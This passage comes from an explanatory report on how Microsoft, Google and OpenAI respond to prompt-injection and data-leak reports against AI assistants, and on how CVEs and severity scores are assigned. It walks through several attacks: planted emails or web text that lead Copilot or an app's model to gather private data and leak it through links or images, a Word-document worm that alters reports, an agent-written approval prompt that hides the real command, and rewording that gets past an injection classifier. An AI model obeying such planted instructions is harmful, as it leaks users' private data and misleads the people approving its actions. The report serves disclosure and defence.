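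Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack. Logue spoke to its security staff at the DEF CON hacker conference, sent the complete report on August 15, 2025, and supplied videos. Microsoft confirmed the flaw on September 8 and fixed it by September 26, according to Cyber Security News. It removed the clickable links from Copilot's diagrams, which also blocked any other wording of the same attack.

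Logue received no bounty because Microsoft 365 Copilot was out of scope at the time, although Microsoft did fix the flaw. A vendor with a limited budget can reasonably restrict bounties to certain products if it publishes the restrictions in advance. But Copilot reads company mail and files, which makes it one of the products where outside testing is most valuable, and researchers who work for money would have had a reason to test other products instead.

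Microsoft's policy soon changed. In December 2025 it paid Rehberger for a leak in the same product, and its 2026 hacking event had a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft told participants that it would review every submission for eligibility and send it to the appropriate program. Logue would have had a better chance of an award if he had reported the same flaw a few months later.

The table separates the vendors' decisions in these cases.

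| Report | Vendor's answer | Treated as a vulnerability | Changed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's four findings (Microsoft) | "Do not qualify as security vulnerabilities" | No | None stated | None stated |
| Root access in Copilot's container (Microsoft) | Moderate severity | Yes | Fixed | No |
| Antigravity backdoor (Google) | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)," then reopened | Under review in November 2025 | Under review in November 2025 | Not at first, with a panel still to decide |
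| Secure Mode bypass in Antigravity (Google) | Not stated | Yes | Fixed February 28, 2026 | Yes |
| Hidden characters in Gemini (Google) | "No action" | No | No | None stated |
| Diagram leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Confirmed September 8, 2025 | Yes | Fixed by September 26, 2025 | No |

### What changed before the vendor looked again

Microsoft reconsidered its position on hidden characters long before Google replied to FireTail. On January 17, 2024, Rehberger reported that Copilot could write invisible tag characters, and Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day. He replied that the rating would be wrong if an attacker combined this behavior with other weaknesses, but got no response, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*.

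Rehberger then built the combined attack. A planted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot search for other emails, copy their contents into invisible characters and attach them to an ordinary-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the hidden text went to Rehberger's server as part of the address. On February 10 he opened a new report and showed that the attack could steal sales figures. Microsoft opened a case three days later. In March he showed that the attack could also steal login codes.

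Microsoft had better evidence in February, which most likely explains its different answer. Publicity does not explain it, because Rehberger had not yet published the full attack. Microsoft opened a new case for a larger attack, so it did not strictly reverse its first rating. That rating was defensible, since invisible characters cannot send data by themselves, but Microsoft was wrong to ignore Rehberger's explanation of how they might be used.

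The prospect of publicity did affect the schedule. On April 8, Rehberger said he intended to present the attack at a conference. The next day, Microsoft asked him to wait until the end of May, and he agreed. In mid-May, Microsoft was still working on a comprehensive fix. By July 2, 143 days after the second report, his demonstration no longer worked. He presented the attack on August 24 with Microsoft's approval.

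Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying the links, but Microsoft did not answer when Rehberger asked how the fix worked. The answer could have helped other vendors, including Google, which received FireTail's report the following year.

OpenAI's reversal happened for a different reason. Developers can use its models to build their own AI apps, and OpenAI keeps logs of the conversations for them to inspect. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows how those logs could leak data that an app had successfully protected:

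1. A bank's app uses an OpenAI model to check a customer's identity. One of its sources is a web page with planted text.
2. The model writes an image link containing the customer's personal data.
3. The app notices the suspicious answer, blocks it and flags the conversation for review.
4. A developer opens the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, which displays the answer as Markdown and loads the image. The customer's data goes to the attacker.

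PromptArmor built a mock version of the app to demonstrate this. The image loaded on OpenAI's site, so only OpenAI could fix the leak. It would still have worked if the bank had blocked images with a content security policy or shown all answers as plain text. PromptArmor also found unsafe images in several tools that developers use to preview and test their apps.

PromptArmor reported the leak through Bugcrowd on November 17, 2025. It supplied step-by-step instructions on November 20 and answered questions on three more days. The report was closed as not applicable on December 4, and PromptArmor then published its findings. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI reopened the report, confirmed the vulnerability and said a fix was under way.

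Bugcrowd's staff had assessed the report, so OpenAI had not seen it. The evidence was the same in January as in December. Publicity mattered because it brought that evidence to people who understood the product.

A wrong closure by an outside screener does more harm than one by the vendor's own staff, because the vendor may never learn that the flaw exists. Outside screening can still work well, as it did when Bugcrowd quickly handled ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. PromptArmor acknowledged that prompt injection is hard to fit into existing vulnerability categories. A flaw in a log viewer may be especially hard to classify, because the planted text enters through one company's app and the data leaves through another company's website.

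Publishing an unfixed flaw is also a poor way to appeal a closed report, because attackers could read PromptArmor's article too, and customers of the affected apps had no way to protect themselves. A second review by the vendor's own staff, at least for reports that demonstrate stolen data, would have been much less risky.

Other cases also suggest that publicity alone is not enough to make a vendor reconsider. Several news outlets covered FireTail's findings in October 2025, but Rehberger found in late November that Gemini still followed invisible instructions. Russell's complaint also attracted attention, but Microsoft defended its decision. Neither FireTail nor Russell had shown private data reaching a stranger. Google reopened Mindgard's Antigravity report after a private objection but announced the product bug only after publication, so either the objection or the article could have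 prompted it to file the bug.

Vendors sometimes reconsider after seeing a draft of the planned publication. The timeline in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* shows that Tenable sent Microsoft its draft on October 20, 2025, and mentioned that it had reproduced the problem that afternoon. Two days later, Microsoft said it was sharing the data with its engineers. Tenable's message contained both new evidence and a warning of publication, so it is hard to know which prompted Microsoft's response.

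Researchers are most likely to change a vendor's mind by demonstrating a data theft from start to finish. For example, OpenAI closed a report of a memory planted in ChatGPT, but acted on a later report in which the planted memory leaked conversations.

This leaves much of the work to the researcher. Rehberger needed 23 days and several techniques to turn his low-severity finding into a convincing attack. A security company can justify such effort because the publicity helps it sell products, but someone working alone may give up after the first closure. The vendor then leaves unfixed a weakness that looks harmless until an attacker finds what else is needed to exploit it. SearchLeak, for example, required three weaknesses, and a vendor judging each separately might have closed all three reports.

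### Is prompt injection a flaw or a limit of language models?

Vendors have closed many reports on the grounds that prompt injection is a limit of the technology, not a flaw in a particular product. Microsoft traces the problem to models' ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language. Developers train models to do this, which lets users give them new tasks without programming, but attackers can write instructions too. Microsoft says indirect injection is challenging to mitigate. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

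Odson and Morris make a similar argument about Antigravity. They say there is no single line of code to patch, and that training a model against one wording of an attack leaves many others that work.

Russell replies that Claude rejected the same inputs that Copilot accepted, and he concludes that Microsoft's controls were at fault, not language models in general. The comparison shows that Microsoft could have blocked those particular inputs, but it is weak evidence against a general limit because Claude might accept a reworded version.

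FireTail's comparison is much stronger. An app can remove invisible characters with ordinary software, however an attacker words the instruction. Since three competitors handle the characters safely, Gemini's behavior is hard to describe as a limit that all language models share.

In his account of the 2024 Copilot attack, Rehberger writes that prompt injection currently has no fix and that he was not surprised to find it in Copilot. He was surprised that planted text could make Copilot search for more emails without asking the user. He recommended that Microsoft stop these automatic searches, make Copilot ignore the invisible characters and preferably stop it from displaying links. None of these changes requires a model that can reliably recognize an attack. After Microsoft's fix, he noted that prompt injection was still possible but his method of stealing data no longer worked.

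Vendors already know that a model can obey a stranger's text, so a report that shows only this describes a known limit. If the report also shows the app sending data to the stranger, it describes a flaw in the app, which the vendor can often repair. The image leak in Antigravity is a flaw of this kind. In Embrace The Red's history of such leaks, Rehberger calls them one of the most common security vulnerabilities in AI applications and lists several vendors that have fixed them, including Google in Bard.

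Vendors have a better excuse for leaving a data leak open when closing it would also remove something users need. On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter asked why Google did not simply deny Antigravity's agent access to a command line. Willison answered that agents are far more useful when they can run the code they write, and that an agent able to run any code can also read any file. By comparison, a coding tool loses very little when it blocks images.

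Another commenter in the thread argued that careful engineering cannot make language models safe because they resemble naive employees more than conventional programs. Even if that is right, companies may still be able to take precautions. As someone replied, employers already protect themselves from dishonest staff by requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions.

Approval works only if the person understands the request. Antigravity displayed a prompt that described an action in harmless terms, without showing the command or the destination, and Odson and Morris's test user approved the action. The agent had written the description under the attacker's influence. The app should have displayed the command.

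Some vendors respond to the limit with a warning. Google, for example, warns new Antigravity users about the risk of data leaks. PromptArmor considers it "extremely implausible" that this will lead people to check everything the agent does, because Google designed the product to run several agents in the background. A warning gives users a choice, but it doesn't help much if they can't follow its advice while using the product normally.

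The hardest cases are attacks that do not need to send data out. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that made Microsoft 365 Copilot quietly change a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished file, so that file could affect the next document. Microsoft's two fixes did not close the underlying flaw.

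Microsoft cannot remove Copilot's ability to read one document and help write another, which this attack uses, because people buy Copilot for it. It could remove hidden text before the model reads a file, but an attacker could then put the instructions in visible text on page 60. Microsoft also could not dismiss the attack as affecting only the user's own session. If Dana's budget report contains altered figures, her colleagues may base decisions on them, and their own Copilot may spread the instructions further.

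## When does a flaw in a hosted assistant get a CVE, and what does its rating mean?

A flaw in a hosted assistant, meaning one that runs on the vendor's computers, usually gets a CVE only if the vendor decides to issue one. Microsoft issues CVEs for critical cloud flaws even after fixing them for every customer, and Google's cloud division has a similar policy. OpenAI generally issues CVEs only for software that people install. A CVE's rating can be hard to interpret. Microsoft labeled SearchLeak, a one-click Copilot leak, "Critical" but gave it a CVSS score in the medium range.

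### Who may issue a CVE

The CVE Program maintains the public list of vulnerabilities and authorizes organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to issue identifiers. There were more than 400 CNAs in late 2024, according to Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Many are vendors that issue identifiers for their own products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the CNA best suited to a product, which for Copilot is Microsoft, the first chance to issue a CVE. But if a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to issue a CVE or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that organization must have another CNA issue the CVE.

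If a vendor won't issue a CVE for a flaw that is not yet public but accepts that the flaw exists, the researcher can ask a "CNA of last resort" for one. If the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a formal dispute instead.

The CVE Program took years to settle whether flaws in hosted services belonged on its list. Its older *CVE Counting Rules* had CNAs ask whether a flaw existed only in an online service. In *CVE for hosted services* (2017), the program's staff acknowledged that they had discussed including such flaws several times without reaching a decision. They now favored it, partly because more software was moving online.

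The current rules recommend a CVE if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. A leak of company mail can therefore qualify even after a server-side fix. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. When all the affected products are fully hosted, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service."

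Under another rule, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique generally does not count as a vulnerability. Aim's EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier with a reworded email. That bypass alone probably would not have justified a CVE, but EchoLeak qualified because it also extracted data.

### What Microsoft, Google and OpenAI publish

Cloud companies used to say nothing about flaws they had fixed themselves unless customers had to do something. In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would issue CVEs for all critical cloud flaws. Lisa Olson, who wrote the announcement, argued that sharing this information would help Microsoft and its partners learn. She acknowledged that some customers would not want to spend time on records that required no action from them, so Microsoft added a column to its online guide that lets them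 filter those records out.

Microsoft has continued to publish CVEs for cloud flaws it has already fixed on its own servers. Security Point Break (2026) reported that the company published eight such CVEs together in May 2026, all rated critical.

Google Cloud announced a similar policy in late 2024 (Kovacs). In 2026 it issued CVE-2026-14934 for a critical flaw that could have let one customer take over another's code repositories, and told customers they did not need to do anything (Google Cloud). It did the same for another critical flaw patched on September 11. But when an outside researcher found ways to access other people's data in Looker Studio, a reporting tool, Google Cloud rated the flaws high and listed no CVE in its September 2025 bulletin.

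Google's CVE announcement covered cloud products, so it does not apply to leaks in the consumer Gemini app. GeminiJack affected a business product, but the public accounts list no CVE for it. Google may have rated it below critical or decided against a CVE for another reason.

OpenAI also became a CNA, and in November 2025 it published a policy under which it "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues." It issues CVEs for important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes. Jailbreaks, false statements by the model and extra precautions that do not fix an exploitable flaw don't qualify.

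This policy fits poorly with the CVE Program's rules, although OpenAI could argue that it looks at whether users need to act, not at the type of technology. The rules also recommend a CVE for any flaw that could cause significant harm, and a leak of private mail can do that even when users have nothing to install. OpenAI may still decline, because the rules only recommend a CVE in such cases. The word "generally" also lets OpenAI make exceptions.

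Someone else could still seek a CVE for ShadowLeak, which Radware has published and OpenAI has acknowledged as a vulnerability. Under the current rules, CNAs should normally accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists.

The CVE list includes at least one flaw in a hosted OpenAI product. CVE-2025-7021 is a flaw in Operator, an agent that used a web browser, through which a fake full-screen page could capture what the user typed (CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)*). The record appeared in July 2025, four months before OpenAI published its policy.

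### The SearchLeak record, field by field

Microsoft published the SearchLeak record, CVE-2026-42824, on June 4, 2026, eleven days before Varonis's findings became public.

| Field | Microsoft's entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Command injection (CWE-77) | The attacker's text acted as a command |
| Impact | Information disclosure | An outsider could obtain private data |
| Severity | Critical | Top of Microsoft's own scale |
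| CVSS base score | 6.5 | Medium on the standard scale |
| User interaction | Required | The victim had to click a link |
| Customer action required | No | Microsoft had already fixed the flaw |
| Publicly disclosed | No | Nobody had published the details |
| Exploited | No | Microsoft knew of no real attack |

SearchLeak's weakness label, CWE-77, comes from a public catalog of flaw types. It originally described programs that fail to neutralize special characters in a command, but the SearchLeak attacker wrote ordinary language. The label fits the injected prompt but not the attack's other two weaknesses, the display-timing flaw and the image fetch through Bing. Microsoft labeled EchoLeak differently, as CWE-74, a broader category of injection (GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*), so a search for one label would miss the other attack.

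The "Exploited" entry is useful, but customers can't easily check it and, as with EchoLeak, Microsoft does not describe what it searched.

CVSS combines an attack's impact with how easy it is to carry out. SearchLeak exposed private data but, by Microsoft's assessment, did not change data or disrupt the service. Under version 3.1 of the standard, its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60, where 0.56 is the value for a high loss of confidentiality. The ease of the attack is:

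8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *U*

The three middle numbers are the values for an attack that works over a network, is not complex and requires no account. *U* is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. The formula gives 2.84 with a click, for a total of 6.43, and 3.89 without one, for a total of 7.48. CVSS rounds these totals up to one decimal place, to 6.5 and 7.5.

Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports two scores for SearchLeak. Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database, a government catalog that adds information to CVE records, gave it 7.5 because it assumed the victim did nothing. Varonis's attack began with a click on a link, so Microsoft's score is the better one.

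The higher score may have come from Microsoft's brief description. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of the record on a security company's site, lists the 7.5 score and describes the flaw as missing authentication, which does not suggest that a victim had to do anything. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) lists the same CVSS settings for a different Copilot flaw, although Microsoft scored that one 9.3 and marked user interaction as required. Both descriptions mention an unauthorized attacker and a network, but neither mentions a click, so an analyst who had only those descriptions could easily arrive at 7.5 both times.

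Copies can also mix numbers from different sources. STAR Labs pairs SearchLeak's 7.5 with a "temporal" score of 5.7, which adjusts the base score for the available fix and the lack of known attack code. The adjustment multiplies the base score by 0.91 and 0.95, which would turn 7.5 into 6.5, so the 5.7 must come from Microsoft's lower base score. A company that copied both numbers would be combining scores from two different assessments.

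### Do Microsoft's severity ratings follow its bug bar?

Under Microsoft's bug bar, a prompt injection that steals data is rated critical if it needs no interaction from the user and important if it needs a click. The table applies that rule to five Copilot attacks and lists Microsoft's scores.

| Attack | CVE | What the victim does | Microsoft's severity | CVSS | Bug bar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
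| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Critical | 9.3 | Critical |
| Reprompt | None confirmed | Clicks a link | Not stated | Not stated | Important |
| Copirate 365 | CVE-2026-24299 | Opens a document and sends a message | Critical | 5.3 | Important |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Clicks a link | Critical | 6.5 | Important |
| CoSnitch | CVE-2026-24301 | Clicks a link | Critical | 8.8 | Important |

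CVE-2026-24307 probably belongs to a flaw other than Reprompt, because Microsoft names the affected product as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Reprompt affected only Copilot Personal. The evidence for a match is that Microsoft published the CVE in January 2026, the month it fixed Reprompt, and that both attacks required user interaction.

Microsoft rated Copirate 365, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and CVE-2026-24307 one level higher than its bug bar suggests. Its ratings match the bug bar for CVE-2025-59272, a Copilot flaw from October 2025 that needed no interaction and that Microsoft rated critical (STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59272* (2025)). They also match for CVE-2026-26133, which needed interaction and which Microsoft rated important (STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026)). Counting EchoLeak, the ratings match the bug bar for three of the seven flaws.

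Microsoft calls the bug bar a guideline, so its staff may have raised the ratings because the attacks reached so much company data. They may also have classed some of the flaws as ordinary information disclosure instead of prompt injection. Neither explanation accounts for Microsoft rating CVE-2026-26133 below SearchLeak. Both flaws exposed data from Microsoft 365 Copilot and needed user interaction, and CVE-2026-26133 had the higher CVSS score, at 7.1 compared with 6.5.

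These seven records are also a biased sample. Microsoft promises CVEs only for critical cloud flaws, so it could have rated many other one-click leaks important and fixed them without publishing a CVE. The records show that Microsoft sometimes departs from the bug bar, but not how often.

The CVSS scores depend heavily on choices that Microsoft doesn't explain. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the settings for EchoLeak, which scored 2.8 points higher than SearchLeak. Only one point of that difference comes from EchoLeak not needing a click. Microsoft also entered a low effect on integrity, which raises the score from 7.5 to 8.2, and a changed "scope," which raises it to 9.3. A changed scope means that a flaw in one system harms something another system controls. Both attacks took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot and sent it out through another Microsoft service, so it is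 hard to see why Microsoft entered a changed scope only for EchoLeak.

If Microsoft had counted the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction, EchoLeak would have scored 8.2, which is high but not critical.

Microsoft gave CoSnitch the same settings as SearchLeak, except that it entered high effects on integrity and availability, which raised the score from SearchLeak's 6.5 to 8.8. Sri Lanka CERT called CoSnitch "High," the correct label for a CVSS score of 8.8, while Microsoft called it "Critical" on its own scale. Someone who saw both labels could think the two organizations disagreed about the danger.

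The Copirate 365 score is lower because Microsoft judged the attack to be complex (STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026)). The flaw would fall near the bottom of a company's work list if the company sorted by CVSS, but at the top if it sorted by Microsoft's severity rating.

### Flaws in software that users install

A CVE has a more obvious purpose when users have to update. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, has a desktop app and a command-line tool that run on the developer's own computer. In July 2026, OpenAI issued CVE-2026-14898 for a zero-click markdown-image leak in the Mac app (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-14898*, 2026). The leak could expose source code and the passwords that programs use.

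Rehberger reported the same kind of leak in ChatGPT in April 2023, and OpenAI marked it "won't fix." By 2026, OpenAI considered such a leak serious enough for a CVE, at least in an installed app. Under its policy, an identical leak on the ChatGPT website would normally not get one. The victim's loss would be the same in both cases, but a developer with an old copy of the Mac app stays exposed until it is updated.

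OpenAI published that identifier within six minutes of reserving it, according to the timestamps in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026). OpenAI's policy is to reserve a CVE early in many cases, while it is still working on a fix, but this identifier can't have helped anyone track the fix before publication.

Two other Codex records involve conventional flaws in the software around the model. In CVE-2026-19591, Codex classified certain commands in PowerShell, a Windows command language, as safe because it read a special symbol differently than PowerShell does (CVE Program's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026)). In CVE-2026-19592, Codex could run an attacker's program while collecting information about a code project. The program ran outside the closed environment Codex uses for commands, without showing the user an approval request. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists this flaw in its security tracker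 (Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*), and its staff can use the identifier to check whether their own software is affected.

OpenAI also issued CVE-2026-11326 for its Atlas browser, with an instruction to upgrade to a specified version or later (CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026)). Microsoft's SearchLeak record includes no such instruction because customers had nothing to upgrade.

A flaw in installed software does not always get a CVE, because the vendor must first accept that the flaw is a vulnerability. Tenable found that a file's name could make GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant in the code editor Visual Studio Code, follow instructions inside the file. In the demonstration, the assistant ran a script that sent another file's contents to an outside server, though some actions needed the user's approval. Microsoft decided on October 3, 2025 that this was not a vulnerability because the editor already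 asks users whether they trust a project. Tenable published an advisory without a CVE and wrote in it that Microsoft will not release a fix.

### Is a CVE useful when there is nothing to install?

The best reason to publish a CVE after a server-side fix is that the fix does not undo earlier thefts. If Dana's employer learns that Copilot could have leaked mail until last week, its security staff may want to search their logs, replace passwords that employees sent by email, or ask Microsoft whether anyone took the company's data. Without a notice, they would have no reason to do any of this.

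Microsoft's SearchLeak record provided little basis for such a review because it did not include the dates when customers were exposed or any signs of an attack to look for. Expert Insights reported that Varonis later advised security staff to look for Copilot search links containing encoded instructions. The CVE helped mainly by letting customers connect that advice to the flaw Microsoft had fixed.

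A shared identifier also lets outsiders add information about a flaw, which they couldn't do if the vendor had fixed it without telling anyone. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attached its own assessment to CVE-2026-24307. It listed no known exploitation, judged the attack hard to automate, and rated the technical impact as total.

The argument against issuing these CVEs is that security staff already have too many. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, or about 192 a day, up from 48,171 in 2025. A record that requires no action takes time away from one that does, and staff who see many such records may start to skip them.

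Some security tools also treat hosted flaws as though customers might still be running unpatched copies. On June 21, 2026, STAR Labs displayed a 0.5 percent estimated chance that attackers would exploit SearchLeak in the next 30 days. Seventeen days earlier, Microsoft had described the flaw as fully fixed. The estimate comes from a general-purpose forecasting system and makes little sense for a service with only one copy to repair.

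A company can solve most of this problem by filtering out records with the hosted-service tag for the staff who install updates and sending them to the staff who investigate incidents. The eight cloud CVEs that Microsoft published together in May 2026 would have added little to a typical day's total. Vendors could make the records more useful by adding the dates of exposure and the log entries to check, though they might have to leave out details that would help attackers find similar flaws.

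### Why counting CVEs would mislead a buyer

Much of the difference in CVE counts between Copilot and ChatGPT could come from their vendors' publication policies, so a buyer who compares the counts may wrongly conclude that Copilot is much less secure. Microsoft has issued at least eight CVEs for Copilot: the four in the table, the three others that test the bug bar, and CVE-2026-26129, another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no customer action (Microsoft). The published accounts of ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and AgentFlayer, all leaks that OpenAI fixed in ChatGPT, give no CVE.

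Suppose one vendor fixes 10 serious leaks and publishes a CVE for each, while another fixes 30 and publishes only three CVEs. The first vendor has more than three times as many CVEs, although the second fixed three times as many leaks. Vendors that pay researchers well or have more products to test also tend to receive more reports.

The number of CVEs also depends on how a vendor groups flaws. The CVE Program recommends separate CVEs for flaws that engineers can fix independently, but one CVE for conditions that depend on each other. SearchLeak could fit either description, because the attack needed all three weaknesses but Microsoft could have fixed each one separately. CoSnitch is a clearer case because its memory flaw worked without the malicious link. That flaw should probably have had its own CVE, but Microsoft published only one for the whole set.

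Even a rise in one vendor's CVE count over time may not mean that its services have become less secure. Microsoft's count would have grown after June 2024 regardless, because the company had started publishing flaws in its cloud services that it previously kept to itself. OpenAI's count could jump in a similar way if the company changed one sentence of its policy.
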